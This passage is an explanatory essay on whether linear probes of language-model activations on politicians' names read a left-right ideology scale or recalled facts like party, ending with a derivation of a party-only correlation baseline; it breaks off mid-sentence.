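# Do probes on politicians' and news outlets' names find ideology or remembered facts?

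## How a name-based ideology probe works, and four things it might be reading

An ideology probe is a small statistical model that estimates where a politician or news outlet stands between left and right, using only the numbers a large language model computes while processing a text. In the best-known experiment, described in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) fitted probes using texts that contained little more than the name of a member of the US Congress. The predictions closely matched how those members vote. They concluded that language models have an internal liberal–conservative axis.

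The conclusion may be right, but the result does not establish it. The letters of a name like "Rand Paul" don't indicate the person's politics, so the probe must be using something the model stored about him during training. The model could have stored several different things, any of which would let the probe succeed.

### Activations, attention heads and linear probes

The language models being probed are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in them. Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the three that Kim and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

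Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, small units that move information from one token to another. Each layer of Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 of them, which makes 1,024 in the whole model. At any given token a head produces a short list of its own, 128 numbers long in this model, and that list is the head's activation. In symbols, if $r_{\ell-1}$ is the list that enters layer $\ell$, then head $h$ computes

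$$x_{\ell,h} = \mathrm{ATTN}_{\ell,h}(P_{\ell,h}\, r_{\ell-1}),$$

where the matrix $P_{\ell,h}$ squeezes the long list down to the head's smaller space. (The term "activation" applies just as well to the output of other parts of a model. Ideology probes usually take the heads.)

The 128 numbers come without labels. To find out whether they contain information about some property, researchers collect activations for many inputs whose property they already know, then fit a predictor, called a probe, that estimates the property from the activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. For an invented activation with only three entries, (0.5, −1.2, 0.3), and weights of (0.4, −0.2, 1.0), the prediction is 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.74, which would mean a firm conservative on a scale from −1 to +1.

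Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple. A more powerful predictor might work out the property on its own from simpler information, so its success would reveal little about the language model. A linear probe is much less able to do this, but it can still add pieces of information together, and much of the dispute over ideology probes is about that addition.

### What the probe has to predict

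Kim and colleagues trained probes to predict DW-NOMINATE, a score that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. The procedure uses congressional roll-call votes to place legislators on a map. Voteview's *About the project* compares it to a road map, on which the closeness of two legislators shows how similar their voting records are. The main dimension runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to about +1 for the most conservative. It alone predicts roughly 83% of individual votes correctly. Adding a second dimension raises the figure only to 85%, so most users ignore it.

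The score summarizes votes, which can differ from what informed people think of a politician. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025), which applies the same probing method to newer models, mentions the criticism that DW-NOMINATE reduces ideology to the divide between the parties. Some placements are also well known for being odd. *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) discusses four Democrats from the left wing of their party, three of whom had scored among the most progressive members until roll calls on border funding moved them. The likely cause is protest voting, in which members of the majority party oppose a bill they would otherwise support. Such votes make up only 1% to 3% of the total, but allowing for them can shift individual lawmakers' scores considerably, according to *Roll-call votes may understate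 polarization in Congress, study finds* (UChicago News).

As their measure of success Kim and colleagues used the Spearman correlation. It ranks the politicians twice, once by predicted and once by actual score, and measures how well the two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between politician $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ politicians without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

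A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Only the order counts, as Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, which uses similar probes for geography and dates. A probe whose predictions all lie between −0.1 and 0.1 would still score 1 if it ranked everyone correctly. In a legislature with two well-separated parties, a probe gets much of the order right just by putting the Democrats to the left of the Republicans.

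### The lawmaker experiment

The experiment used all 552 people with a score in the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021: 449 in the House (including non-voting delegates and members who took over a seat midway), 102 in the Senate, and the President. Kim and colleagues picked this Congress because it ended before September 2022, when Llama-2's training text stops. That is sensible if the aim is to find political information in a model, but it also means that the training text could have included information about everyone on the list.

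Kim and colleagues used one prompt for each of the 552 politicians. It asked the model to "Generate a statement by [NAME], a politician in the United States" and supplied the opening words of the answer, "In 2019, [NAME] said that". They ran each prompt through the model and recorded the activation of every attention head. The probe does not need the model to finish the sentence.

They do not state explicitly at which token they recorded it. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a Brown University thesis that repeats the experiment, uses the last token of the prompt and attributes this choice to them. If so, the activations come from the word "that", which ends all 552 prompts. Any difference between politicians at that position must therefore come from the name, through attention heads, which move information between tokens.

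Next they fitted a separate linear probe for every head, by a method called ridge regression. With $y^{(i)}$ for the DW-NOMINATE score of lawmaker $i$, $x^{(i)}_{\ell,h}$ for the activation of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\theta$ for the list of weights, the procedure looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\ell,h} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i}\left(y^{(i)} - \theta^{\top}x^{(i)}_{\ell,h}\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

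The first term is the total squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a probe with 128 weights and a few hundred lawmakers to learn from would fit chance patterns in the sample. Kim and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ and chose 1. When the penalty is removed, the best Llama-2 head's score drops from 0.854 to 0.818.

They tested the probes with two-fold cross-validation. They divided the lawmakers at random into two halves of 276, fitted each probe on one half and used it to predict the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two Spearman correlations. They also averaged the predictions of the best heads, with the following results.

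| Model | Best single head | Best non-linear probe | Average of 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 (layer 15) | 0.855 | 0.870 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 (layer 16) | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 (layer 24) | 0.872 | 0.885 |

These are high correlations. The non-linear probes, small neural networks that can combine activations in more complicated ways, do about as well as the linear ones, which Kim and colleagues take as support for the idea that ideology corresponds to a straight direction in the space of activations. Reporting the best of 1,024 heads inflates the result only slightly, since the best heads reach only about 0.15 when the scores are shuffled among the lawmakers.

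The information is also spread across many heads. Many heads in the middle layers reach about 0.8, the ten best heads of Llama-2 all lie between 0.837 and 0.854, and an average over 512 heads, half of the model's total, still gives 0.848. We would expect this spread whether the probes were reading a salient fact about a person, especially party, or a general ideological scale that many parts of the model use, so it does not help to choose between the two.

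The result has held up in further tests. Nourji got the same 0.854 on Llama-2, 0.881 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.833 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and found correlations between 0.798 and 0.874 for three Congresses that sat between 1999 and 2005. There is little doubt that activations from these prompts predict the scores, but it is still unclear why.

The lawmakers in the held-out half are new to the probe, but the language model's training text included both halves. If the model stored a fact about all 552 people in the same form, the probe could learn from one half how to decode that fact and then decode it for the other half. Cross-validation guards against a probe that memorizes its own training examples, but it can't rule out that the probe is reading facts the model memorized about the politicians.

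### Four readings of the result

Kim and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They write that, since the prompt contains "the lawmaker's name and little else", one may wonder whether the performance "simply reflects models having 'memorized' exact DW-NOMINATE scores". They think it likely that the scores appear in the training data, and they respond with further tests on essays, news outlets and steering the model's output. But the exact score is only one thing a model might have memorized, and probably not the most likely one.

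The simplest alternative is that the probe reads stored party membership. American news text routinely puts a politician's party next to their name, as in "R-KY", so a model has many chances to link the two. Suppose a head's activation contains a direction that separates Republicans from Democrats and nothing else useful to the probe. The probe would then give each politician roughly their party's average score. It would rank nearly all Democrats to the left of nearly all Republicans, but it would not separate moderate from extreme members within either party.

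In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) re-examined the probes that Gurnee and Tegmark had trained to predict the coordinates of places from their names. A probe on Llama-2-7B's activations explained 87% of the variance in the coordinates. A predictor of this kind, which assigned every place its country's average position, explained 96%. Within countries, the probe ordered places poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

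However, when Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The model held finer information that the original probe had barely used, because getting the country right improved its predictions much more. An ideology probe fitted to both parties at once could similarly understate what a model stores about differences within a party.

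On the second reading, the one that worried Kim and colleagues, the probe reads a stored copy of the published score. *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* (Lewis, Poole and colleagues, 2026) offers these scores as a free download. The model may recall the score even though the prompt asks for a statement and not a number. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking explicitly for a place's coordinates or a book's release date made little or no difference to their probes, which suggests that a name alone brings up much of what a model has stored. I think a stronger objection to this reading is that models of this modest size would have to retain a precise decimal for hundreds of people, many of them obscure.

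Politicians with odd scores offer a way to test whether the probe reads a stored score. It would then place Ocasio-Cortez and her three colleagues among the moderate Democrats, whereas a probe that reads a stored reputation would place them at the left edge of the party.

The third possibility is that the model stores many separate facts about a politician, such as party, home state, caucus and reputation, and that the probe adds them up. Gurnee and Tegmark explain this idea most clearly, again for places. Suppose a model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, each with its own direction in the activations. A probe could then weight each country's direction by that country's latitude. Its predictions would look like a map, but the model would represent only country membership, and the geography would come entirely from the labels used to train the probe.

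The political version works the same way. Write the activation as a sum of features, $x \approx \sum_k f_k v_k$, where $f_k$ is 1 if the politician has attribute $k$ and 0 otherwise, and the directions $v_k$ have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. With weights $\theta = \sum_k a_k v_k$ the probe's output is

$$\theta^{\top}x \approx \sum_k a_k f_k .$$

If the probe learns from the training half to add 0.45 for being a Republican, 0.15 for belonging to a hard-line caucus and 0.10 for a libertarian reputation (the numbers are invented), a politician with all three attributes gets a score of 0.70. The prediction is graded and may be quite accurate, yet nothing in the model corresponds to 0.70. This probe is linear, so the finding that linear probes do as well as non-linear ones cannot rule this reading out. The party reading is the special case in which only party has any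 weight.

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to test the idea by training probes with one country left out, then using them to predict the locations of that country's towns. They measured error as the share of other places whose predictions land nearer the true location, so chance is 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is much worse but still far better than chance. They call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same pattern. Barenholtz set a harder test by leaving out whole continents, and every representation did worse than guessing the continent's average position. The lawmaker experiment splits the lawmakers into random halves, so each probe learns from members of both parties and never has to extend a scale to a group it has not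 seen.

On the fourth reading, the probe has found a common left–right scale. The model itself would combine what it has stored about a politician into a position on this scale, and use the same scale for outlets and arguments. Kim and colleagues favour this reading, and it is the only one that the phrase "represented ideology" properly describes. It is also the strongest claim of the four, because it concerns what the model computes and uses, whereas a probe by itself shows only what an outside observer can extract.

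A model needs remembered facts to judge a politician's ideology. Everything a language model contains about a real politician came from text, and even a model with an excellent left–right scale would have to retrieve something about Rand Paul before placing him on it. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, grant that training text links politicians' names directly to their beliefs, and that repeating such links may take little synthesis. Schein also co-authored the lawmaker experiment. People do something similar when they call Bernie Sanders a socialist without knowing much about his politics. The useful questions are which facts the probe reads, and whether the model or the probe combines them.

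The readings can also be true in combination. A head might carry party strongly and reputation weakly, and some heads might carry a scale while others carry only its ingredients. This makes it important to know how much of the correlation each ingredient could earn alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every probe score between a floor, which is what some simple set of inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what all the available information could predict. With $R^2$ for the share of variance explained, the quantity of interest is

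$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Garg applied this approach to four influential probing studies of language models, using a floor computed from the input text, and found that some of their claims held up while the text largely explained others. For politicians, the text of a bare name reveals very little, so the floor should instead come from a predictor given each politician's party label. Kim and colleagues report a baseline from shuffled scores, which is much easier to beat.

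### What each reading predicts

All four readings predict the same overall pattern across the 552 lawmakers, so telling them apart requires other cases. The most direct test compares members of a single party, because a probe that reads only party membership could not distinguish between them. Under the other three readings, the probe could still order members of a party to some extent. Those readings differ mainly in which politicians the probe would misplace.

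Testing a probe on unknown names alone does little to distinguish the four readings. If the training text contained nothing about a person, the model has nothing to retrieve, and the probe should fail under all four, apart from any hints in the name about sex, ethnicity or region. A failure would show that the probe depends on stored knowledge, which nobody disputes. A more informative test adds a description of the person's views to the prompt without mentioning a party. A model with a common scale should be able to place the person from the description.

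News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE score and belong to no party, so if the probe works on them, that is evidence against it reading a stored copy of the score. It is weaker evidence against the probe reading party, because a model may well have stored that Fox News is close to the Republicans. Using text that names no politician or outlet also keeps the probe from relying on facts stored about a name, although particular words can still be associated with a party. The table shows the results we would expect if the probe read only one of the four things.

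| What the probe reads | Members of one party | Unknown names | News outlets | Text without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored party membership | No order beyond chance | Failure | Coarse sorting, where text ties an outlet to a party | Failure, unless the wording evokes a party |
| A stored copy of the score | Close to the published order, odd placements included | Failure | Failure | Failure |
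| Many stored facts, which the probe adds up | Partial order, wrong where the facts mislead | Failure, or a weak guess from hints in the name | Patchy success, where outlets and politicians share features | Patchy success |
| A common left–right scale | Graded order, as far as the model has information on each member | Failure on the bare name, success once the prompt describes the person's views | Graded order | Graded order of arguments |

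## What a model retrieves when it reads a politician's name

In all four interpretations of the lawmaker experiment, the model first reads a name and retrieves something it stored during training. Researchers have studied this retrieval closely, though mostly with athletes, cities and companies. Their results show where in the model the retrieved information ends up and why a probe could find a politician's party there even when the prompt has nothing to do with parties.

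### From a name to a set of associations

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, then collects information from them in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward network works on each token separately and adds its result to that token's list of numbers, so it can supply new information about a token but can't bring in anything from other tokens.

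Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this division of labour to find out how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly, disabled parts of its computation, and measured how much worse its completions became.

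In the middle and upper layers, blocking the sentence's last token from taking information from the name cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the remaining words, which specify the kind of fact needed, cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to pick up the kind of fact first and then draw on the name.

To see what information the name's last token held by then, they converted its list of numbers into words, using the same step that turns a model's final list into a prediction. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the person or thing named. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's words included "Indonesia", "Jakarta" and "government", but also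 "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So a name brings up many associations, some of them loose or wrong.

The last token of the name matters most because these models process text from left to right. In "Rand Paul", only the numbers at "Paul" can reflect both words. Most of the enrichment at this token comes from feed-forward networks in the early layers. When Geva and colleagues switched off these networks in ten consecutive early layers, the share of related words fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they switched off the attention heads in those layers.

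The final step is extraction. In 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, the attention heads of at least one layer gave the last token an update whose top-scoring word was the answer. Just before this, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the words at the name, so the heads had selected it from many others. Some heads also store facts themselves. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly linked part of the name to the answer. Ideology probes take their input from heads, so the heads a probe reads could themselves store a link between a surname and a party.

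Later work broadly supports this account but finds that the details vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the two newer models on which Nourji repeated the lawmaker experiment. When they blocked parts of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the name, the early feed-forward networks again mattered most. In most Qwen models, blocking the early attention heads also did marked damage. Another of their tests still pointed to the feed-forward networks in Qwen, but they argue that this test underrates attention because information can bypass a blocked head. The models Nourji probed may therefore store facts in different components, but in both families the facts become available at the last token of the name.

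Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked more closely at the enrichment step in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the numbers at the name after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". In this example it did once the name had passed through layer 9, so it didn't need the later layers to process the name further. They then looked for layers that could be left out by giving those layers numbers from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The model still answered "German" when only layers 4 and 8 processed Merkel's name and the others processed Gates's.

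For most of the facts they tried, retrieval used several layers, often not adjacent, and finished in the early or middle layers. There was usually at least one backup route, longer and deeper than the first. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the heads that predict ideology well are widely spread, since any head in a later layer can read a fact once it has reached the name's last token.

The retrieved attributes are also specific to the name. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) measured how far the feed-forward updates at the last name token pointed towards that entity's own attributes, then subtracted the same measure for other entities' attributes. The difference at its peak layer ranged from 0.073 to 0.395 across models, where zero would mean the updates pointed equally towards both.

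### Why party should be easy to read

A probe needs more than the presence of a fact, because a linear probe can only use information that a weighted sum can recover. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested when this is possible. They collected 47 relations, such as the sport a person plays or the capital of a country. For each one they approximated everything the model does between the name and the answer by a single linear formula,

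$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the list of numbers at the name's last token in some middle layer, $o$ is the list from which the model predicts the next word, and $W$ and $b$ are a matrix and a list of constants estimated from eight examples. (They also multiply $W$ by a constant that corrects its scale.) For almost half of the relations, the formula picked the same word as the full model for more than 60% of names. It failed on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that relations like this one have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

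If party works like the successful relations, a linear probe for it must exist. A model scores each candidate for the next word by multiplying $o$ with a list of numbers that belongs to the word. Write $u_R$ and $u_D$ for the lists of "Republican" and "Democrat". Leaving aside a rescaling step, the difference between the two scores is

$$(u_R - u_D)^{\top}(Ws + b) = \theta^{\top}s + c, \qquad \theta = W^{\top}(u_R - u_D),$$

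with $c$ a constant. The right-hand side has the form of a linear probe on the numbers at the name. An attention head at the end of the prompt then takes in $\alpha V s$ from the name, where $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to that token and $V$ is the fixed matrix that squeezes the list down to the head's 128 numbers. If the party direction $\theta$ survives the squeeze, a probe on the head can find it as well.

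Researchers have found such a head for one fact about people, which sport an athlete plays. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls this fact for baseball, basketball and American football players, and described the results in a series of posts in December 2023. The team selected 1,500 athletes whose sport the model knew, then replaced everything the model does to the name from layer 16 onwards with a linear probe. The probe needed no training on examples because it was built from the weights of one attention head and the model's output weights for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

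In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked why the linear formula works for some relations and not for others. In the model OLMo-3-7B, it reproduced 87.5% of the answers about capital cities but only 7.5% of those about people's fathers. They measured what each name evokes when followed by the neutral wording "is known for", without using any information about the relation. Across 28 relations, this measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success. The formula tended to work better for facts that a name readily evokes, and party is surely among the first things that most politicians' names evoke.

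Relations are also easier to decode when they have few possible answers. The gender associated with a first name decoded 29 percentage points better than the trend for its prominence would predict. Rohweder and colleagues explain that although no name is known chiefly for its gender, there are only two possible answers. American party membership is nearly as simple. The researchers also found that relations decoded better when the name and the answer appeared together in more of the model's training documents, with a correlation of 0.46. This also favours party, because news text often prints it beside the politician's name.

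In the prompt "In 2019, Rand Paul said that", the early layers should combine "Rand" and "Paul" at the second token, where feed-forward networks add whatever the model has stored about him: senator, Kentucky, Republican, libertarian, doctor, son of Ron Paul. At the word "that", attention heads in later layers collect what is useful for continuing the sentence, including party, which helps predict what a senator would say. But party would already be present at "Paul", whatever came next. This extrapolates from other kinds of fact, since party is not among the relations whose prominence Rohweder and colleagues tabulate.

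In the one example involving a politician, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J the words "Bill Bradley was a" and applied their linear formulas for sport and for university. Both formulas produced confident answers at the name. Bradley, a former US senator, had played professional basketball and studied at Princeton, neither of which was in the prompt.

Retrieval need not be limited to party. A model would retrieve "Libertarian" and "Kentucky" in the same way, and a probe could add them up into something that looks like a graded score, as in the third of the four readings. The research on recall makes it very likely that party is available from a name. It bears much less on whether a position on a left–right scale is available, since that is a quantity and not a word that could complete a sentence.

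### Reversing the letters of a name

If a politician's name alone makes a model retrieve their party, a probe should still find the party when the prompt has nothing to do with politics. Earlier experiments on other facts suggest that it would. The team at Google DeepMind gave Pythia only an athlete's name, without the usual sentence about sport, and could still read the sport from an early layer with little loss of accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues prompted GPT-J to give wrong answers, for instance by stating that the capital of England is Oslo and adding "Repeat exactly". GPT-J gave the true answer in only 3% of 11,891 cases. But their linear formula, applied to the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), ranked the true answer first in 63% of cases and among the top three in 78%, which indicates that the model had retrieved the fact even though its output did not use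 it.

Nourji ran the corresponding test on US politicians as a name-only control. The control used the members of the 116th Congress and their real DW-NOMINATE scores, but replaced the request for a statement with the instruction "Reverse the characters in '[NAME]'. Output only the reversed string." The rest of the procedure stayed the same, including taking the activations from the last token of the prompt. The table gives the Spearman correlation for the best head.

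| Model | Request for a political statement | Letter reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.854 | 0.771 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.881 | 0.682 | 0.199 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.141 |

Reversing letters has nothing to do with politics, yet most of the correlation remains. The square of a Spearman correlation is the share of the variance in one ranking that the other accounts for. The letter-reversal probes account for about 82% as much variance as in the original result for Llama-2, 60% for Llama-3.1 and 69% for Qwen. When Nourji shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlations fell to about zero, so the method does not produce correlations this high from noise.

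The recall research suggests how political information could reach the end of a prompt even when the task doesn't require it. To reverse a name, a model needs its spelling, starting with the last letter of the surname. The heads at the end of the prompt therefore have to use the name's last token, where the party is also stored. Unless a head's weights filter out everything except spelling, it will also copy some of the political information. The heads probably need the earlier tokens as well, since *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* found that even the best models could reconstruct the full name from its last token for only up to 65% of entities.

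The control also affects which heads score well. Nourji ranked all of a model's heads by probe score under each prompt and compared the rankings. The rankings for letter reversal and the political prompts agreed at 0.48 to 0.62, compared with less than 0.25 when the scores were shuffled. So many of the same heads carry the signal in both tasks, though the overlap is far from complete. With the political prompt, the rankings for different Congresses agreed at 0.95 to 0.99, and the rankings for Congress and the European Parliament agreed at 0.85 to 0.92.

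Nourji takes the higher agreement among the political prompts as a sign that political framing adds structure beyond name recognition. But those prompts also share almost all of their wording, which the letter-reversal prompt does not, so the ranking of heads may partly reflect how the model carries information from the name to the end of a particular sentence. To test this, one could keep the political wording and train probes to predict something unrelated to ideology, such as a politician's age. If the same heads ranked highest, their ranking would be little evidence of political structure.

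The drop in the correlations themselves, between 0.083 and 0.199, is just as hard to interpret. To prepare a political statement, a model may work out where the speaker stands on a left–right scale, a step that reversing letters doesn't require. That would favour the common-scale reading. But the political prompt also makes retrieval easier in at least three ways.

The prompt repeats the name, the second time just two words before the point where Nourji recorded the activations. It also makes party and reputation useful for predicting the next word, so later heads are more likely to extract them. Describing the person as "a politician in the United States" helps when several people share a name. Rohweder and colleagues found that the last part of a name can lead a model to retrieve associations with the wrong person. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Israel" and "Holocaust",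 which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. Similarly, the 116th Congress had a member called Adam Smith, but a model that has to reverse the letters of his name might well retrieve the economist.

A cleaner comparison would record the activations at the last token of the name, where they cannot depend on later text. In "Generate a statement by Adam Smith, a politician in the United States", the first mention of the name comes before the description, so the activations there would show what the model retrieves from the name without the description. The middle layers would be a sensible place to look, because *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) had the most success recovering names there. Another prompt could ask directly for the politician's party. If it raised the probe's score as much as the request for a statement does, extra retrieval would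 be enough to explain the gap. Nourji tried neither variation.

The control also cannot separate the effect of party from that of more detailed knowledge about a politician. Nourji scored the probes on both parties together, so a correlation of 0.771 could come from party labels, reputations or a mixture. The thesis attributes part of the signal to "a politician's name, party, public profile, or political reputation". It lists as future work analyses that control for party, tests on the names of people who are not politicians, and interventions on the model.

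### Names in congressional hearings

A study of congressional hearings shows how much a name can add when the text itself is political. For *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) collected transcripts of 16,130 committee hearings from the 108th to the 117th Congress and split them into more than three million utterances. They then trained a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a Republican or a Democrat had asked a given question. Each utterance in the transcripts starts with the speaker's name, as in "Mr. Brooks."

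With the names removed, the model identified the correct party 59.04% of the time. Always guessing the party with more questions would have given 51.66%, so the wording of the questions added about 7 percentage points. Leaving the names in raised accuracy to 92%, about 40 points above the baseline.

Rudra and colleagues suggest that BERT's numbers for the names reflect how other texts refer to politicians of each party. That would be retrieval of the kind described above, but there is a simpler explanation. They fine-tuned BERT itself on labelled questions, rather than only fitting a probe to a finished model, and each example was a single utterance. Many of the dataset's 1,774 committee members speak repeatedly, so the same name could appear in both the training and the test examples. BERT could have learned during fine-tuning that questions beginning with "Mr. Brooks" carry the label "Republican",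 even if it knew nothing about him before.

The lawmaker experiment avoids this problem because it tested each probe only on politicians who were not in the half used to fit it. Splitting the hearings by member too, so that nobody's questions appear in both the training and test sets, would show how much of BERT's 92% came from its original training.

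## What a probe that knew only party would score

Suppose someone ranks the members of Congress by party alone, with all Democrats tied on the left and all Republicans tied on the right. If the parties are equal in size, this ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.866 with the true one. The best attention head that Kim and colleagues found in Llama-2 reached 0.854, and the best heads in their other two models also scored below 0.866.

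The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, because a probe practically never produces ties. Some arithmetic with ranks gives a fairer baseline.

### The baseline for two separate parties

A Spearman correlation is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks. We rescale the ranks so that the most liberal member has rank 0 and the most conservative has rank 1. The left party holds a share $p$ of the seats, and the right party holds the remaining $q = 1 - p$. We assume that every member of the left party is more liberal than every member of the right party.

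The left party then fills the ranks from 0 to $p$, with an average of $p/2$, and the right party fills the ranks from $p$ to 1, with an average of $p + q/2$. These averages are always exactly 1/2 apart. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, and the distance between the party averages contributes $pq/4$ of it. So party accounts for a share $(pq/4)/(1/12) = 3pq$ of the variance in ranks, and the correlation between a bare party label and the true ranking is the square root of that share:

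$$\rho_{\text{label}} = \sqrt{3pq}.$$

Equal parties give $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.866$. A split of 55% to 45% gives 0.862, so the exact balance of seats hardly matters.

A linear probe gives every politician a slightly different number. Even if party were the only relevant thing in a head's activation, the rest of the activation would still vary from name to name, and the probe would turn this variation into an arbitrary order within each party. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the within-party correlations, meaning the Spearman correlations between predicted and actual scores among the members of each party alone. If the predictions separate the parties perfectly, the overall correlation is

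$$\rho = 3pq + p^3 r_1 + q^3 r_2.$$

The first term is the part of the score that comes from separating the parties. The cubes appear because the left party's ranks cover a range of width $p$, so their variance is $p^2/12$, and this is multiplied by the party's share of the legislature, $p$. For parties of equal size, the formula becomes $0.75 + 0.25\,\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average of the two within-party correlations. A probe that separates the parties but orders their members at random therefore scores 0.75, and perfect order within both parties adds only another 0.25.

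With eight legislators, four in each party, the sums are short enough to do by hand. Their true ranks run from 1 to 8. A bare label gives the four on the left a shared rank of 2.5 and the four on the right a shared rank of 6.5, and its correlation with the true ranks is 0.87. Now take a prediction that gets both parties right but orders each of them exactly backwards, so that the predicted ranks are 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6, 5. The rank differences within each party are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 40 over both parties. The correlation is

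$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40}{8 \times 63} = 0.52.$$

This prediction puts every pair of party colleagues in the wrong order, yet its correlation would still be respectable in most of social science. Random order within the parties would give 0.76 on average. That is lower than the score for the party label alone, although both contain the same information, because randomly ordering two colleagues lowers the correlation more than tying them does.

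### What the published correlations imply

The formula can also be solved for the average within-party correlation. If the parties are equal in size and a probe separates them perfectly, an overall correlation of 0.854 implies a within-party average of (0.854 − 0.75)/0.25, or about 0.42. The highest figure that Kim and colleagues report, 0.885 for the average of 32 heads in Vicuna, implies 0.54. These within-party values are new calculations from the published overall correlations, not measurements from the experiment.

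The calculation requires that the parties' actual scores not overlap, which is a safe assumption. Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022) reports that overlap on DW-NOMINATE ended in the House in 2002 and in the Senate in 2004.

Perfect separation of the parties in the predictions is less certain, because Kim and colleagues do not report how many lawmakers their probes placed on the wrong side. Any such mistakes would lower the part of the score that comes from party. The probes would then have to order lawmakers better within each party to reach the same total, so the true within-party figures could well be higher than 0.42 and 0.54.

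Luck can raise the score, however, because the published result comes from the best of 1,024 heads. When the researchers shuffled the scores among all lawmakers, the best head still reached about 0.15. If luck raised the average within-party correlation by the same amount, a probe that knew only party would score 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79.

The published scores are clearly above the party-only score and are hard to explain if the heads only distinguish Republicans from Democrats. But the extra information looks modest. A within-party correlation of 0.42 means the predicted order accounts for about 17% of the variance in ranks among party colleagues, and 0.54 means 29%. Some of this could still come from party, if a model links certain members to their party more firmly than others.

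By contrast, party could explain Nourji's letter-reversal scores with little or nothing else. The score for Llama-2, 0.771, is below 0.79. The two newer models scored 0.682 and 0.692, which are below 0.75, so their probes probably placed some members on the wrong side. Suppose a probe places a share $a$ of each party's members on the correct side, makes its mistakes at random and orders the members on each side at random. If the parties are the same size, its expected score is $0.75\,(2a-1)$, so it would have to place 95% or 96% of members correctly to score 0.682 or 0.692. A probe that misplaced more members but ordered members of the same party better could get the same scores, so we can't conclude from them that the probes found only party.

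### How much of the variance party explains

Rank correlations ignore the size of errors. Kim and colleagues also report the share of variance in the actual scores that each model's best probe explains, which is 0.821 for Llama-2, 0.832 for Mistral and 0.830 for Vicuna. The party-only baseline here is a predictor that gives every member their party's average score. If the averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart and the scores within the two parties have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it explains

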